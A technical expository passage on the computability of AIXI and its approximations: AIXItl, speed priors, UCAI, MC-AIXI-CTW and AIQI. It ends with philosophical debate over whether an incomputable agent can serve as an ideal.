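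The same paper studies embedded agents, which don't separate themselves from their environment. A single program, called a universe, generates both the actions and the percepts, and the agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. If the agent's hypotheses are the lower semicomputable universes, the agent itself isn't lower semicomputable, so none of its hypotheses describes a universe that contains it. The paper looks for a larger class that is no more incomputable than necessary. Theorem 5.29 shows that an embedded version of AIXI with an infinite horizon is computable with a reflective oracle, and that universes containing such agents belong to the class. Some reflective oracle is limit computable, so this embedded AIXI is in Δ⁰₂.

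The paper also constructs a different oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions only about the universal mixture's own predictions and leaves lost probability out of the mixture. For each bit it produces, a program using this oracle must fix a limit on its number of questions before asking any. Exact planning can require infinitely many questions, even over a few steps, so Theorem 5.31 covers only agents that plan a finite number of steps ahead and tolerate a small error at each step. Over time, the number of steps can grow and the error can shrink. The existence theorem doesn't place the oracle in the arithmetical hierarchy, so it doesn't follow that these agents are limit computable.

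## What does it cost to make AIXI computable?

AIXI is incomputable because no program can tell which of its hypotheses will go on producing percepts. A designer can remove this obstacle by limiting how long each hypothesis may run, but the resulting agent is still far too slow to use, because it has to run an astronomical number of programs and search a tree of futures that grows exponentially. Restricting the agent to simple kinds of environment can make it fast, but then it is no longer universal. No agent avoids incomputability, slowness and loss of universality all at once, since Leike and Hutter proved that no computable agent can be AIXI.

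### Planning in a known environment

Planning can take a lot of computation even for an agent that, like AIMU, already knows its environment. Suppose the environment is a Markov decision process, meaning that it is always in one of finitely many states, and the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and reward. If the agent can see the state, it can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, this takes about 100 · 10 · 1,000², or a billion, multiplications. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that this problem is P-complete. An algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in its size, but using many processors at once probably wouldn't shorten that time drastically.

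Planning becomes much harder if the agent sees only part of the information about the state. The best action may then depend on the whole history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this version is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is no larger than the number of states. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A tree search needs little memory because it can examine one future at a time, but most complexity theorists expect that no method solves PSPACE-complete problems in polynomial time.

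Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no program can determine, for every partially observed problem with an infinite horizon, whether some policy has a value above a given number. This holds even if the agent discounts future rewards. A program can still compute a discounted value to any precision by ignoring everything beyond the effective horizon, as it can for AIMU. The discounted question is undecidable only because the value might exactly equal the given number.

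AIXI's hypotheses include environments with no fixed list of states, so in general it has to treat every history as a separate state. With two actions and four percepts, a full search 10 steps ahead covers 8¹⁰ futures, or about a billion, and one 20 steps ahead covers about 10¹⁸.

### Limiting the hypotheses

The most direct way to make AIXI computable is to leave out the long and slow hypotheses. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter defines a mixture of all the environments that have a program of at most l bits and whose probabilities take at most t time steps to compute. If there are A actions and E percepts, and the agent looks h steps ahead, choosing one action takes time of the order

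(A · E)ʰ · 2ˡ · t

With two actions, four percepts, h = 5 and l = 100, this comes to about 4 · 10³⁴ times t.

Hutter expects this agent to do well if the true environment is in the restricted class. Its running time is about 2ˡ times that of a brute-force planner that already knows the environment. Hutter considers that planner a poor standard of comparison. In chess, the agent would match a player that searches every line of play in the time available, and such a player is very weak. A good chess program is selective about which lines it examines, and limiting the *hypotheses* does not make the agent's search selective.

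### Searching for programs with provable claims

AIXItl, which Hutter outlined in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, limits the length and running time of *policies* instead. It tries all short, fast programs for choosing actions and follows the one that seems best. Deciding which is best is difficult because the value of a policy under ξ is incomputable.

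Hutter's solution is to make each program output a number along with its action. This number, the program's claim, is meant to be a lower bound on the reward that the program would collect under ξ if it controlled all later actions. A program is a *valid approximation* if its claim never exceeds that value, after any history. AIXItl considers only programs for which a formal system can prove this. It works as follows:

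1. Go through all binary strings of length n and pick out those that encode a proof that some program is a valid approximation. Keep each of these programs.
2. Discard every program longer than l bits.
3. Run all the remaining programs on the history so far, for at most t time steps each. If a program doesn't finish in time, set its claim to 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim.
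5. Observe the next percept and return to step 3.

Programs with useful provable claims exist. The value Hutter uses omits the division by ξ(h), so a program can approximate it from below. Such a program can spend a fixed time searching for a good plan, output the lower bound found so far as its claim, and follow the plan until it finds one with a better bound. This makes its claims true by construction.

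There are 2ˡ⁺¹ − 1 binary strings of at most l bits, and each may run for t time steps, so choosing an action takes time of the order 2ˡ · t. Each additional bit of program length doubles the time. If l is 100, about as much information as 12 characters of text, and t is a billion, there are about 2.5 · 10³⁰ programs to run, for a total of 2.5 · 10³⁹ time steps. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 80 trillion years to choose one action, nearly 6,000 times the age of the universe.

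The initial search through proofs is even slower. It checks 2ⁿ strings, and each check takes time of order n², so the whole search takes time of order n² · 2ⁿ. A proof about a program normally has to be much longer than the program itself. Even if n is 1,000, which is very short for a proof, the search takes about 10³⁰⁷ time steps. AIXItl runs the search only once, but in that time it could choose about 10²⁶⁷ actions. AIXItl's own program is short because, apart from a fixed part, it only has to store the numbers l, t and n.

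Hutter later found a way to avoid the factor 2ˡ. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes an algorithm that takes a program and searches for proofs that faster programs compute the same function. It always runs the program with the lowest proven time bound. It takes about 5 times as long as the fastest such program, plus additional terms that include the time needed to find the proof. By Hutter's account, this method replaces the factor 2ˡ with an even larger additive constant.

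### What AIXItl is optimal at

Hutter's Theorem 14 states that, after every history, AIXItl's claim is at least as high as that of any program that has at most l bits, takes at most t time steps per action, and has a proof of validity no longer than n. Hutter calls this being "effectively more or equally intelligent". The theorem compares claims, though, not the rewards the agents receive.

The difference matters because AIXItl can switch programs at every step. Suppose program p has a ten-step plan worth 0.9 and reports 0.9 at the first step. A valid program may understate its value but not overstate it, so p may report 0 at the second step even though its plan is going well. If another program then reports 0.1, AIXItl follows it instead and may lose most of the reward expected from p's plan. The same can happen if p runs out of time at the second step. Hutter recognises that programs may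 be unable to continue each other's strategies, and compares this to taking over a chess game from another player. He considers switching less of a problem between games or other loosely connected episodes.

AIXItl also ignores ability that can't be proved. It chooses a mediocre chess program that can justify a claim of 0.01 over a superb one that can justify only a claim of 0. Hutter doubts that good decisions and their justifications can be completely separate in sophisticated programs, but concedes that it might not be possible to turn the justification into a provable bound in a reasonable time.

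### A machine on which AIXItl finds nothing

The choice of formal system can matter even more. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike takes Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, as the formal system and constructs a universal machine for which AIXItl never finds a valid program, whatever the values of l, t and n.

Let q be a program that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic and stops if it finds a contradiction. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, q runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove that it does. Any universal machine can be modified so that at step k it first runs q for k time steps. If q has stopped, the machine outputs a claim of 2, whatever program it was given. Values are at most 1 in Leike's version, so this claim would be too high. Peano arithmetic therefore can't prove that any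 program is a valid approximation on this machine, because it would have to prove that q never stops.

Since q never stops, the new machine's outputs are identical to the old one's, so the mixture ξ and AIXI are also the same for both machines. Only AIXItl changes, because its behaviour depends on what a formal system can prove about the machine. A stronger formal system could prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but Leike points out that the same trick works against any system that can't prove its own consistency.

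A weaker requirement would avoid this problem. Hutter mentions checking each claim when the program makes it, instead of proving in advance that all its claims will be true. If the value depends on a fixed number of future steps, a proof of one claim only has to show that q doesn't stop within some fixed time. Peano arithmetic can prove that by tracing q's computation step by step. An agent that required only a proof of the current claim could therefore still find programs to follow on Leike's machine.

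### When AIXItl approaches AIXI

Hutter writes only that AIXItl should converge to AIXI "in some sense" as l, t and n grow. We can be more specific if the formal system can verify how the universal machine works. For any history and any ε > 0, some program then has a provable claim within ε of the best possible value. Once l, t and n are large enough to admit this program, the highest claim is also within ε of the best value. A valid claim never exceeds the value of taking the accompanying action and acting optimally afterwards, so the value of AIXItl's action is within ε of the best.

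The limits required depend on the history. If the agent has an unlimited future and ε is small enough, no fixed limits suffice for every history, because AIXItl is a program and no program is ε-optimal for AIXI at that ε. On Leike's machine, AIXItl doesn't converge even for a single history.

Leike calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated". Since ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable, there is a program whose successive outputs settle on the agent's actions. Stopping this program after a fixed time also gives a computable agent, which approaches ε-optimal AIXI on every universal machine as the time increases. This agent does not need a formal system but, unlike AIXItl, it has no guarantee for any particular time limit.

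### Penalising running time

AIXItl puts a hard limit on running time. A speed prior instead reduces a program's weight gradually as its running time increases. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2002, and *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) introduced a variant. Both are versions of Solomonoff's prior M for predicting sequences, and neither includes actions.

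Schmidhuber's definition uses an algorithm called FAST, which works in phases. Phase i runs every program of b bits, for each b up to i, for 2^(i−b) time steps. Short programs thus get more time, and every program gets twice as much time in each new phase. The prior, written S_Fast, is

S_Fast(x) = Σᵢ 2⁻ⁱ · Σ 2⁻ᵇ

where the inner sum covers the programs that print x in phase i. Up to a constant factor, a program of b bits that prints x in s time steps contributes 2^(−2b)/s. In the variant by Filan and colleagues, written S_Kt, it contributes 2⁻ᵇ/s, so the length counts only once.

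Suppose there are two programs for x. One is 10 bits long and takes 2²⁰ time steps, while the other is 20 bits long and takes 2⁵.

| Prior | Short, slow program | Long, fast program | Larger contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻²⁰ | short, slow |
| S_Fast (up to a constant) | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁵ | short, slow |
| S_Kt | 2⁻³⁰ | 2⁻²⁵ | long, fast |

The penalty for time makes both priors computable. Under M, a program that hasn't printed anything after a billion steps might still add its full weight later, so nobody can bound the error of an approximation. Under S_Kt, such a program can add at most a billionth of that weight. More generally, strings that take more than s steps to compute have a total probability of at most 1/s.

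Computing the priors is still slow. The first k phases of FAST take about k · 2^(k+1) time steps, and the later phases can add at most 2⁻ᵏ to S_Fast(x). A program that contains an n-bit string x has a little over n bits, so S_Fast(x) is at least roughly 2^(−2n). About 2n phases are therefore enough, and the total time is exponential in n. For S_Kt, the part still missing after k phases shrinks only in proportion to 1/k, because many programs slightly longer than k bits might each add a little. About 2ⁿ phases may be necessary, which would make the total time doubly exponential in n. Ignoring smaller factors, a 10-bit string takes about a million steps for S_Fast and 10³⁰⁸ for S_Kt.

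These figures are upper bounds, but Filan and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time program can approximate either prior within a small relative error. If such a program existed, it could be used to compute, in polynomial time, a sequence that it predicts wrongly at every step. Both priors make few errors on sequences computable in polynomial time, so the program could not be a close approximation of either.

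### What speed priors can learn

The range of data that a speed prior provably learns to predict is narrower than M's:

| Prior | Time to compute the probability of n bits | Data it provably learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| M | no program can | all computable measures |
| S_Fast | exponential | sequences that a program prints in polynomial time |
| S_Kt | doubly exponential | measures that a program can estimate in polynomial time |

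Estimating a measure in polynomial time means computing a semimeasure that is always at least some fixed fraction of it. S_Kt can therefore learn random sources, such as a biased coin, as well as fixed sequences. The proof for S_Kt doesn't work for S_Fast, because S_Fast counts program length twice, which in effect squares the probability of the data. For a fair coin, the bound on the number of extra errors then grows linearly with the sequence's length, so it guarantees nothing. Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast does fail on some random sources.

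When S_Kt does learn, the penalty for time adds few errors. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² time steps. S_Kt then gives those n bits a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰/n². A standard bound of Hutter's limits the number of errors to twice the negative natural logarithm of this probability. For a million bits, S_Kt makes at most 1,441 errors and M at most 1,386. As n grows, the limit for S_Kt rises with the logarithm of n, while the limit for M stays the same.

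*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* uses RSA encryption to show what a speed prior gives up. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring a public key. AIXI could easily predict the decrypted messages, because a short program can factor the key and decrypt them, and AIXI weights programs without regard to their running time. A speed prior gives this program very little weight because trying all possible factors would take so long.

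An earlier method, published by Vladimir Vovk in 1989, predicts in polynomial time. But its user has to choose the polynomial in advance, and it is guaranteed to learn only sources simple enough for that choice. S_Kt covers all polynomials at once but cannot be computed in polynomial time. Carnap faced the same choice between a predictor that belongs to the class of patterns it learns and one that learns every pattern in a class it doesn't belong to.

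### Hypotheses that always stop

Another approach is to write the hypotheses in a language whose programs always stop. In *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018), Katayama defines a family of agents this way, called UCAI, for Unlimited Computable AI. One suitable language is a typed lambda calculus, a small programming language whose rules exclude endless loops. UCAI needs no limit on program length, and programs in its language can simulate a Turing machine with any given time limit.

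The sum over infinitely many hypotheses is now computable. Every program eventually gives its answer, and the programs beyond a large enough length have negligible total weight, so a finite calculation gives the sum to any precision. UCAI represents values as streams of digits and computes only as many digits as it needs. Comparing two streams can still take forever if the values are equal, so an agent that must always act has to stop at some digit and accept a small error.

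The diagonal argument still applies to UCAI. An environment that runs UCAI and rewards every deviation from its choices is computable, but it lies outside UCAI's environment class because a language in which every program stops can't express its own interpreter. UCAI also leaves the problem of speed unsolved, since short programs in such languages can run far longer than any realistic time limit before they stop.

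### A program that ran

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built the first approximation of AIXI fast enough to use. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces both computationally demanding parts of AIXI. It learns with context tree weighting, an existing method for predicting bits, and plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of examining all of them.

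The agent turns its history into a string of bits. Each of its hypotheses is a tree that looks at some of the most recent bits, up to a maximum of D, and gives a probability for the next one. For example, a tree might give one probability if the last bit was 1, another if the last two bits were 10, and a third if they were 00. The agent estimates each probability by counting. If a ones and b zeros have followed a given context, it takes the probability of another one to be

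(a + ½) / (a + b + 1)

After three ones and no zeros, this is 3.5/4, or 7/8. Actions are part of the context, but the agent doesn't predict them. As in AIXI, simpler hypotheses get more weight. A tree's prior weight is 2⁻ᶜ, where c is the number of bits needed to describe its shape.

The number of trees of depth up to D is of the order 2^(2^D), far too many to run one by one. Context tree weighting gets the exact weighted sum from a recursion. Let KT(n) be the probability that the counting rule gives to the bits seen so far in context n. The mixture's probability for these bits is then

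P(n) = ½ · KT(n) + ½ · P(0n) · P(1n)

where 0n and 1n are the contexts that look one bit further back. The first term covers the trees that stop at n, and the second covers those that distinguish the two longer contexts. At the maximum depth, P(n) is just KT(n). A new bit changes P only for the contexts that match the latest history, of which there are D + 1. With D = 96, the agent updates 97 numbers to average over about 2^(2^96) trees. It stores only contexts that have occurred, so by the estimate in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), memory grows at most in proportion to the number of steps times D.

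To plan, the agent repeatedly simulates a future with its model. Each simulation has four stages:

1. Starting from the current history, choose actions inside the search tree built so far and sample percepts from the model.
2. On leaving the tree, add a new node.
3. Choose random actions from there to the horizon.
4. Use the total reward to update the average at every node along the path.

In the first stage, the search picks the action with the highest score. An action's score is its average reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, plus C · √(ln T / Tₐ), where T is the number of visits to the node, Tₐ is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and C is a constant. The second term is larger for actions that have rarely been tried, so the search samples them too. Suppose C is 0.5 and the search has visited a node 100 times. Action α has an average of 0.6 from 90 trials, and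 action β has 0.5 from 10 trials. Their scores are about 0.71 and 0.84, so the search tries β next.

As the number of simulations grows, the estimated values converge in probability to those of a full search with the same model. The model keeps learning within each simulated future, so the agent can value an action for the information it will bring, as AIXI does.

Veness and colleagues tested MC-AIXI-CTW on small games. One was rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays rock again after winning with rock, and otherwise plays at random. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then to play paper. Scissors scores 0 on average, but a third of the time it loses to rock, which makes the opponent's next move predictable. This strategy averages 1/4 per round. An agent that looked only one step ahead would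 have no reason to choose scissors. Other tests included Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card game, and finding a goal on a grid of 16 squares. With enough computing time, MC-AIXI-CTW could learn to play these games optimally.

MC-AIXI-CTW gives up universality to gain this speed. It considers only patterns in which the next bit depends on at most the previous D bits. It can't represent an environment that repeats whatever happened 1,000 steps ago if D is too small to reach back that far, or one that behaves differently at prime-numbered steps. More data or computing time doesn't help, because no tree in the mixture describes these environments.

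### Predicting rewards without a model

*An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) still teaches context tree weighting and Monte Carlo tree search as the practical route to AIXI. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) instead describes AIQI, an agent that predicts how much reward it will collect over the next H steps after each possible action, without modelling its environment or simulating futures. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability it acts at random.

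The agent learns these predictions from its past rewards, using a Bayesian mixture of predictors. It doesn't know how much reward followed an action until H steps later, so AIQI uses several mixtures in rotation. Each one predicts only at every N-th step, where N is at least H, so the result of its last prediction is known before it makes the next.

Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's value eventually comes within any chosen ε of the best possible value in the true environment and stays there, with probability 1. Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic policy achieves this in every computable environment when ε is below 1/4, so AIXI has no such guarantee. The same techniques extend Kim and Lee's guarantee to a version of Self-AIXI that explores at random, without the additional condition that Catt and colleagues needed.

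Kim and Lee also built a computable version, AIQI-CTW, which uses context tree weighting for its predictions. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the grid, running each test eight times. MC-AIXI-CTW ran 200 simulations per action in the first two games and 40 on the grid. In rock-paper-scissors it looked 4 steps ahead, so it simulated up to 800 steps for every real one. AIQI-CTW simulated none, and it collected more reward in the same computing time in all three games. But to keep the tests manageable, Kim and Lee shortened the runs of MC-AIXI-CTW and reduced its simulations on the grid. They note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play with orders of magnitude more computation, so the comparison favours AIQI-CTW only when computing time is limited.

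An agent without a model can also misjudge actions when it learns from someone else's behaviour. Kim and Lee describe a game with episodes of H steps. Pressing button 1 at every step earns a reward of 1 at the end, pressing it first and then deviating earns nothing, and starting with any other button earns a small reward. If the past data come from a player who picks each episode's first button at random and usually deviates after starting with button 1, AIQI learns that starting with button 1 rarely earns a reward, and chooses another button. An agent that had learned the rules would plan the whole sequence. The guarantee for AIQI covers only histories that its own actions have produced.

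The guarantee also requires a grain of truth, meaning that AIQI's mixtures must include the true probabilities of its future rewards, which depend on its own later choices. Kim and Lee meet this condition with a reflective oracle, which no program can compute. AIQI-CTW has only context trees of limited depth, which generally can't describe rewards that depend on choices shaped by the agent's whole history.

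## Can an agent that cannot be computed serve as an ideal?

Researchers use AIXI as a description of what a perfect learner would do, not as a design to build. Leike and Hutter argue that such an ideal is meant to show how one could solve the learning problem in theory, and that it is useless if no ordinary Turing machine can approximate it. They conclude that an ideal agent can be incomputable but must be limit computable (Δ⁰₂), because the limit computable functions are the ones with an anytime algorithm.

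ε-optimal AIXI meets this criterion under the recursive value V, but for some universal machines it doesn't under the iterative value W. Exactly optimal AIXI under V also fails for some machines, but that failure hardly matters. Limit computable policies come within any chosen ε of the best value, so insisting on the exact policy can gain at most ε in reward. It makes more sense to apply the criterion to the value an agent can reach than to its exact list of actions. Leike and Hutter come close to this view when they call AIXI a suitable candidate although they could show only an ε-approximation to be limit computable.

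### Standards that nobody carries out

The criterion may be too strict. As Leike and Hutter remark, chess and go become trivial with unlimited computing power, because a program could expand the whole game tree. No real computer can do this for chess, yet the definition of perfect play guides the design of chess programs, which search part of the tree and estimate the rest. But perfect chess is computable, so the example shows only that an infeasible ideal can be useful, not that an incomputable one can.

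Program termination is a better test. Programmers often want a program to halt on every input. This property is Π⁰₂-complete, so no program can make guesses about whether other programs have it that converge to the right answer in every case. It is still a useful standard, because programmers can prove that many particular programs meet it and can design languages in which every program does. Likewise, particular agents can be ranked by a standard even when no general method ranks all agents by it. W is not limit computable in general, but a few lines of arithmetic were enough to rank two policies by W in the environment with the risky action.

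Philosophers disagree about idealised reasoners in much the same way. Sterkenburg compares Solomonoff's prior to ideal epistemology, which looks for norms of rationality that no limited reasoner could satisfy but real reasoners could approximate. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* instead builds computability into the norms. Some theories of rational belief allow probabilities that add up correctly for finitely many events but not for infinitely many. The paper proves that, on a large class of spaces, no such assignment of probabilities is computable, and concludes that limited agents can't have beliefs of this kind.

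If some ideals need no algorithm, it is unclear why they should have to be limit computable (Δ⁰₂). For a limit computable quantity, there is a program that takes a running time and gives a nearly correct answer if that time is long enough. For a Δ⁰₃ quantity such as W∗, the program takes two numbers, here a search depth and a running time, and how large the second must be depends on the first. Nobody knows how large is large enough in either case. One could therefore argue that the important line is between computable quantities, which come with an error bound, and all others.

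However, when the estimates depend only on running time, running the program for longer always works eventually. When they depend on both depth and running time, no computable rule for choosing the running time from the depth makes them converge in every case, because such a rule would make the quantity limit computable. Someone who keeps increasing both may therefore get wrong estimates forever.

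The choice of level also affects which problems look solvable. Reflective oracles let Bayesian agents reason about equally powerful agents, but when the oracles were first introduced, it was unclear whether anything approximable could do the same. Asking for limit computability made the question precise, and the discovery of a limit computable reflective oracle showed that the answer is yes.

### No error bound

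The criterion may also be too weak. Suppose a program guesses whether another program p halts, starting with "no" and changing to "yes" if p halts. Someone who trusts the guess after N steps will be wrong if p counts to N + 1 and then halts, because the guess is still "no" at step N. Such a p is short even if N is 10¹⁰⁰, since writing that number down takes only 333 bits.

Choosing a different waiting time for each program doesn't help. Suppose a computable rule gives a waiting time T(p) for every program p. By a standard result, a program can use its own text, so we can write a program that computes its own waiting time, runs for longer than that, and then stops. The guess for this program also changes too late.

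The same is true of AIXI. For every universal machine and every small enough ε, no computable policy is ε-optimal. So if a program's outputs converge to an ε-optimal policy, any computable rule for when to stop it and act will give an action that differs from the program's final output after infinitely many histories. If there were only finitely many such histories, we could correct the actions with a table, and the ε-optimal policy would be computable.

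A weaker assurance is possible because late halting times are rare. If a program stops after exactly t steps, it is a description of t, because anyone can run it and count the steps. Most large numbers have no description much shorter than their binary digits. For example, fewer than 2¹⁰¹ numbers have a description of at most 100 bits, so, ignoring a constant, at most about one in a billion of the numbers up to 2¹³¹ can be the halting time of a 100-bit program. Calude and Desfontaines (2015), in *Anytime Algorithms for Non-Ending Computations*, turned a result of this kind into an anytime algorithm for the halting problem and showed that its cut-off time can't be improved significantly. But rarity gives a probability that a particular program will still halt only if we assume something about how halting times are distributed. The wait in this example is also about 3 · 10³⁹ steps, far too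 long for any computer.

Limit computability doesn't restrict a program's early guesses. We could change a program that converges to ε-optimal AIXI so that it outputs the same action for its first 10¹⁰⁰ steps. It would still converge, but its output would be worthless in any computation that anyone could run. This is awkward for Leike and Hutter, who justify their criterion by its usefulness in practice. At best, limit computability is a necessary condition for a useful ideal. It rules out ideals that we couldn't approach even with unlimited computing time, but it doesn't limit how much time the others need.

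Sterkenburg draws the harsher conclusion that a limit computable predictor is no longer universal if its user follows a computable rule for when to accept the current guess. If the rule isn't computable, the user still can't compute the predictions.

### The price of completeness

Solomonoff did not regard incomputability as a defect. A complete method of prediction, in Solomonoff's sense, eventually discovers any regularity that a program can describe. No computable method is complete, because for any computable predictor one can build a computable sequence that it fails to predict. In 1997 Solomonoff wrote that algorithmic probability could be a "gold standard" for methods of induction despite being incomputable (quoted in Neth 2022, *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*). Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), who also support algorithmic probability, call incomputability its main drawback in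 *Algorithmic probability*.

The argument from completeness is sound, but it doesn't identify a single standard. Wyeth's mixture D also gives positive weight to every computable measure, so it is complete in the same sense as M. *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* concludes that this arguably undermines the claim that M is the canonical prior. Because M and D make different predictions, they can also rank the same two computable methods differently.

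### What counts as an approximation?

In the doctoral thesis *Universal prediction* (2018), Sterkenburg concludes that Solomonoff's definition can't be understood as a universal method of prediction. Sterkenburg's later chapter examines the strongest case for the definition, a guarantee about losses. Let the loss on each bit be −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave it. Because M(x) is at least w(μ) · μ(x), M's total loss exceeds μ's by at most log₂(1/w(μ)) bits on every sequence. If w(μ) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, for example, M's total loss never exceeds μ's by more than 1,000 bits.

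Sterkenburg compares this guarantee to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach argued that we can't show that induction will succeed, but perhaps we can show that it succeeds if any method does. M can't provide such a defence because it isn't a method that anyone could use.

Sterkenburg objects that if supporters give up on a usable method and value M only because it learns every computable source, a weighted sum of all the computable measures would do as well. That sum assigns proper probabilities, and it rests on the more natural assumption that the data come from a computable measure. M was attractive as a compromise between learning everything and being computable, but one could equally say that it meets neither requirement, since it isn't computable and its class of hypotheses is larger than necessary.

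Another problem with the idea of a gold standard is that every computable predictor approximates some version of M. Take the predictor that always gives the next bit a probability of 1/2. We can build a universal machine that copies the rest of its input to its output if the first input bit is 0. If the first bit is 1, it waits a billion steps and then runs an ordinary universal machine. Approximating this machine's prior with a time limit below a billion steps gives the 1/2 predictor, at least for strings short enough to copy in that time. As the time limit grows, the approximation converges to a Solomonoff prior.

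*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) makes the claim in its title, but by Sterkenburg's argument the coin-flip predictor is also a computable approximation to Solomonoff induction. To make the claim informative, one must fix the universal machine in advance and show that language models approximate its prior *well*. The paper also argues that because the prior is semicomputable, computable functions can approximate it increasingly well. This is true of M(x) but not of M's predictions.

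Fixing the machine first answers part of the objection. For a given ξ, the shortfall V∗(ξ, h) − V(π, ξ, h) measures how far any policy π is from ideal after history h, so some approximations can be better than others. But the shortfall depends heavily on the machine, since under some universal mixtures even a policy that does nothing is almost optimal at the start.

Sterkenburg grants that there might be good arguments for preferring one machine. But those arguments would favour certain assumptions about the data, which every computable learner needs anyway, and Sterkenburg would rather examine those assumptions directly. The theory also gives no reason to prefer simple hypotheses, because the proof that M learns requires only that every hypothesis have positive weight. Without a preferred machine, the advice to approximate M amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, and the theory's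 mathematics is hardly needed to support that advice.

This objection is most damaging if we want to use the ideal as a guide to building a learner, and less so if we use it in proofs, where we can reason about an arbitrary machine to establish what holds for all machines.

### Two approximations that never agree

Neth shows that two common defenses of M can't be used together. Supporters answer the objection that M depends on an arbitrary choice of machine by saying that all versions of M converge to the same predictions as data accumulate. They answer the objection that M is incomputable by saying that we can use computable approximations. But these approximations need not converge to each other, so the first defense may fail for them.

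The first reply rests on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Suppose that every event with positive probability under p also has positive probability under p′. Then, with probability 1 under p, the largest difference between the updated probabilities that p and p′ assign to any event tends to 0 as observations accumulate. Any two versions of M, once normalised, meet this condition in both directions, because each includes the other with a fixed positive weight.

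Two computable approximations can move towards complete disagreement as they see the same evidence. Let p′ treat the data as fair coin flips, and let p give weight 1/2 to fair coin flips and 1/2 to the sequence 000… forever. By Sterkenburg's argument, both are approximations to some version of M. After ten zeros, p gives a probability of 0.999 that all the remaining bits will be 0. Under p′ that probability is 0, however many zeros have appeared. Before seeing any data, p gives this polarisation a probability of 1/2. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved the general result in 2018: if p gives positive probability to some event that has probability 0 under p′, then p gives positive probability to such polarisation.

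If we accepted only approximations that give probability 0 to the same events, they would all rule out the same computable patterns in advance, because every computable measure gives probability 0 to some computable sequence. Neth points out that Solomonoff's approach was supposed to avoid assumptions of this kind.

A reviewer suggested another way out, which is that a reasoner might really believe M and use the approximations only to calculate and report those beliefs. Neth accepts that this would escape the dilemma but doubts that anyone can really believe M, because a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior. Improving the approximation over time doesn't help either, because an agent that follows a fixed schedule, such as running every program for t steps at time t, is still a single computable predictor.

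The dilemma is also limited, because two approximations that both give positive weight to the true source of the data converge to the true probabilities, and therefore to each other. They can disagree permanently only if at least one gives the true source zero weight.

For any finite amount of data, even exact versions of M can disagree about the next bit. Given any finite string x, one universal machine can put 99% of its weight on x followed by 1s forever, and another on x followed by 0s forever. After seeing x, the first predicts a 1 and the second a 0, each with at least 99% confidence.

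The expected number of bad predictions by an exact version of M is limited, however. Let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program for the true source μ, and let M's error at each step be the difference between the probabilities that M and μ assign to a 1. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected sum of the squared errors is at most about 0.35 · K(μ), a result Leike and Hutter restate. If K(μ) is 1,000, the sum is at most about 350, so the expected number of predictions that are off by more than 0.1 is at most about 35,000. The theorem doesn't give a step after which no more of them will occur.

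### What a computable version inherits

Many of M's guarantees hold for any Bayesian mixture if restricted to the sources in that mixture. The loss bound, for example, follows from the inequality between a mixture and its components, and the proof doesn't use computability. The total loss of a mixture of 1,000 equally weighted predictors is never more than 10 bits above that of the best one.

| Guarantee | Universal mixture | Computable mixture over a smaller class |
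|---|---|---|
| Total loss stays within a constant of μ's | for every lower semicomputable μ | for every μ in the class |
| Learns the true probabilities | for every computable source | for every source in the class |
| Two versions with different weights converge | yes, with probability 1 | yes, if both cover the same sources |
| A program can act almost optimally for the mixture | not if ε is small enough | yes, if the mixture is a proper measure and the discount totals are computable |

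The last row applies the result for AIMU to the mixture itself, which also requires that a program can compute the conditional probabilities. A computable version thus gains a usable policy and loses only the claim to cover every computable environment. This loss is serious if the true environment is outside the mixture's class, as it can be for MC-AIXI-CTW. AIXItl inherits less from AIXI because its guarantee covers only provable claims.

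An agent with a smaller class of environments can still have AIXI's faults. For example, a computable mixture can have a dogmatic prior that keeps the agent from exploring, because an environment that punishes every departure from a computable policy is itself computable.

### A ceiling on intelligence

An ideal can also serve as an upper bound, which nobody has to approximate. *From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 report from Google DeepMind, uses AIXI in this way. It studies advanced AI both by extrapolating from today's systems and by considering what the best possible agent could do. Its measure of intelligence is Legg and Hutter's, the expected reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. By definition, AIXI has the highest score of any policy, so no computable agent can exceed it. This bound applies only to the weighted average, so another agent can do better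 than AIXI in a particular environment.

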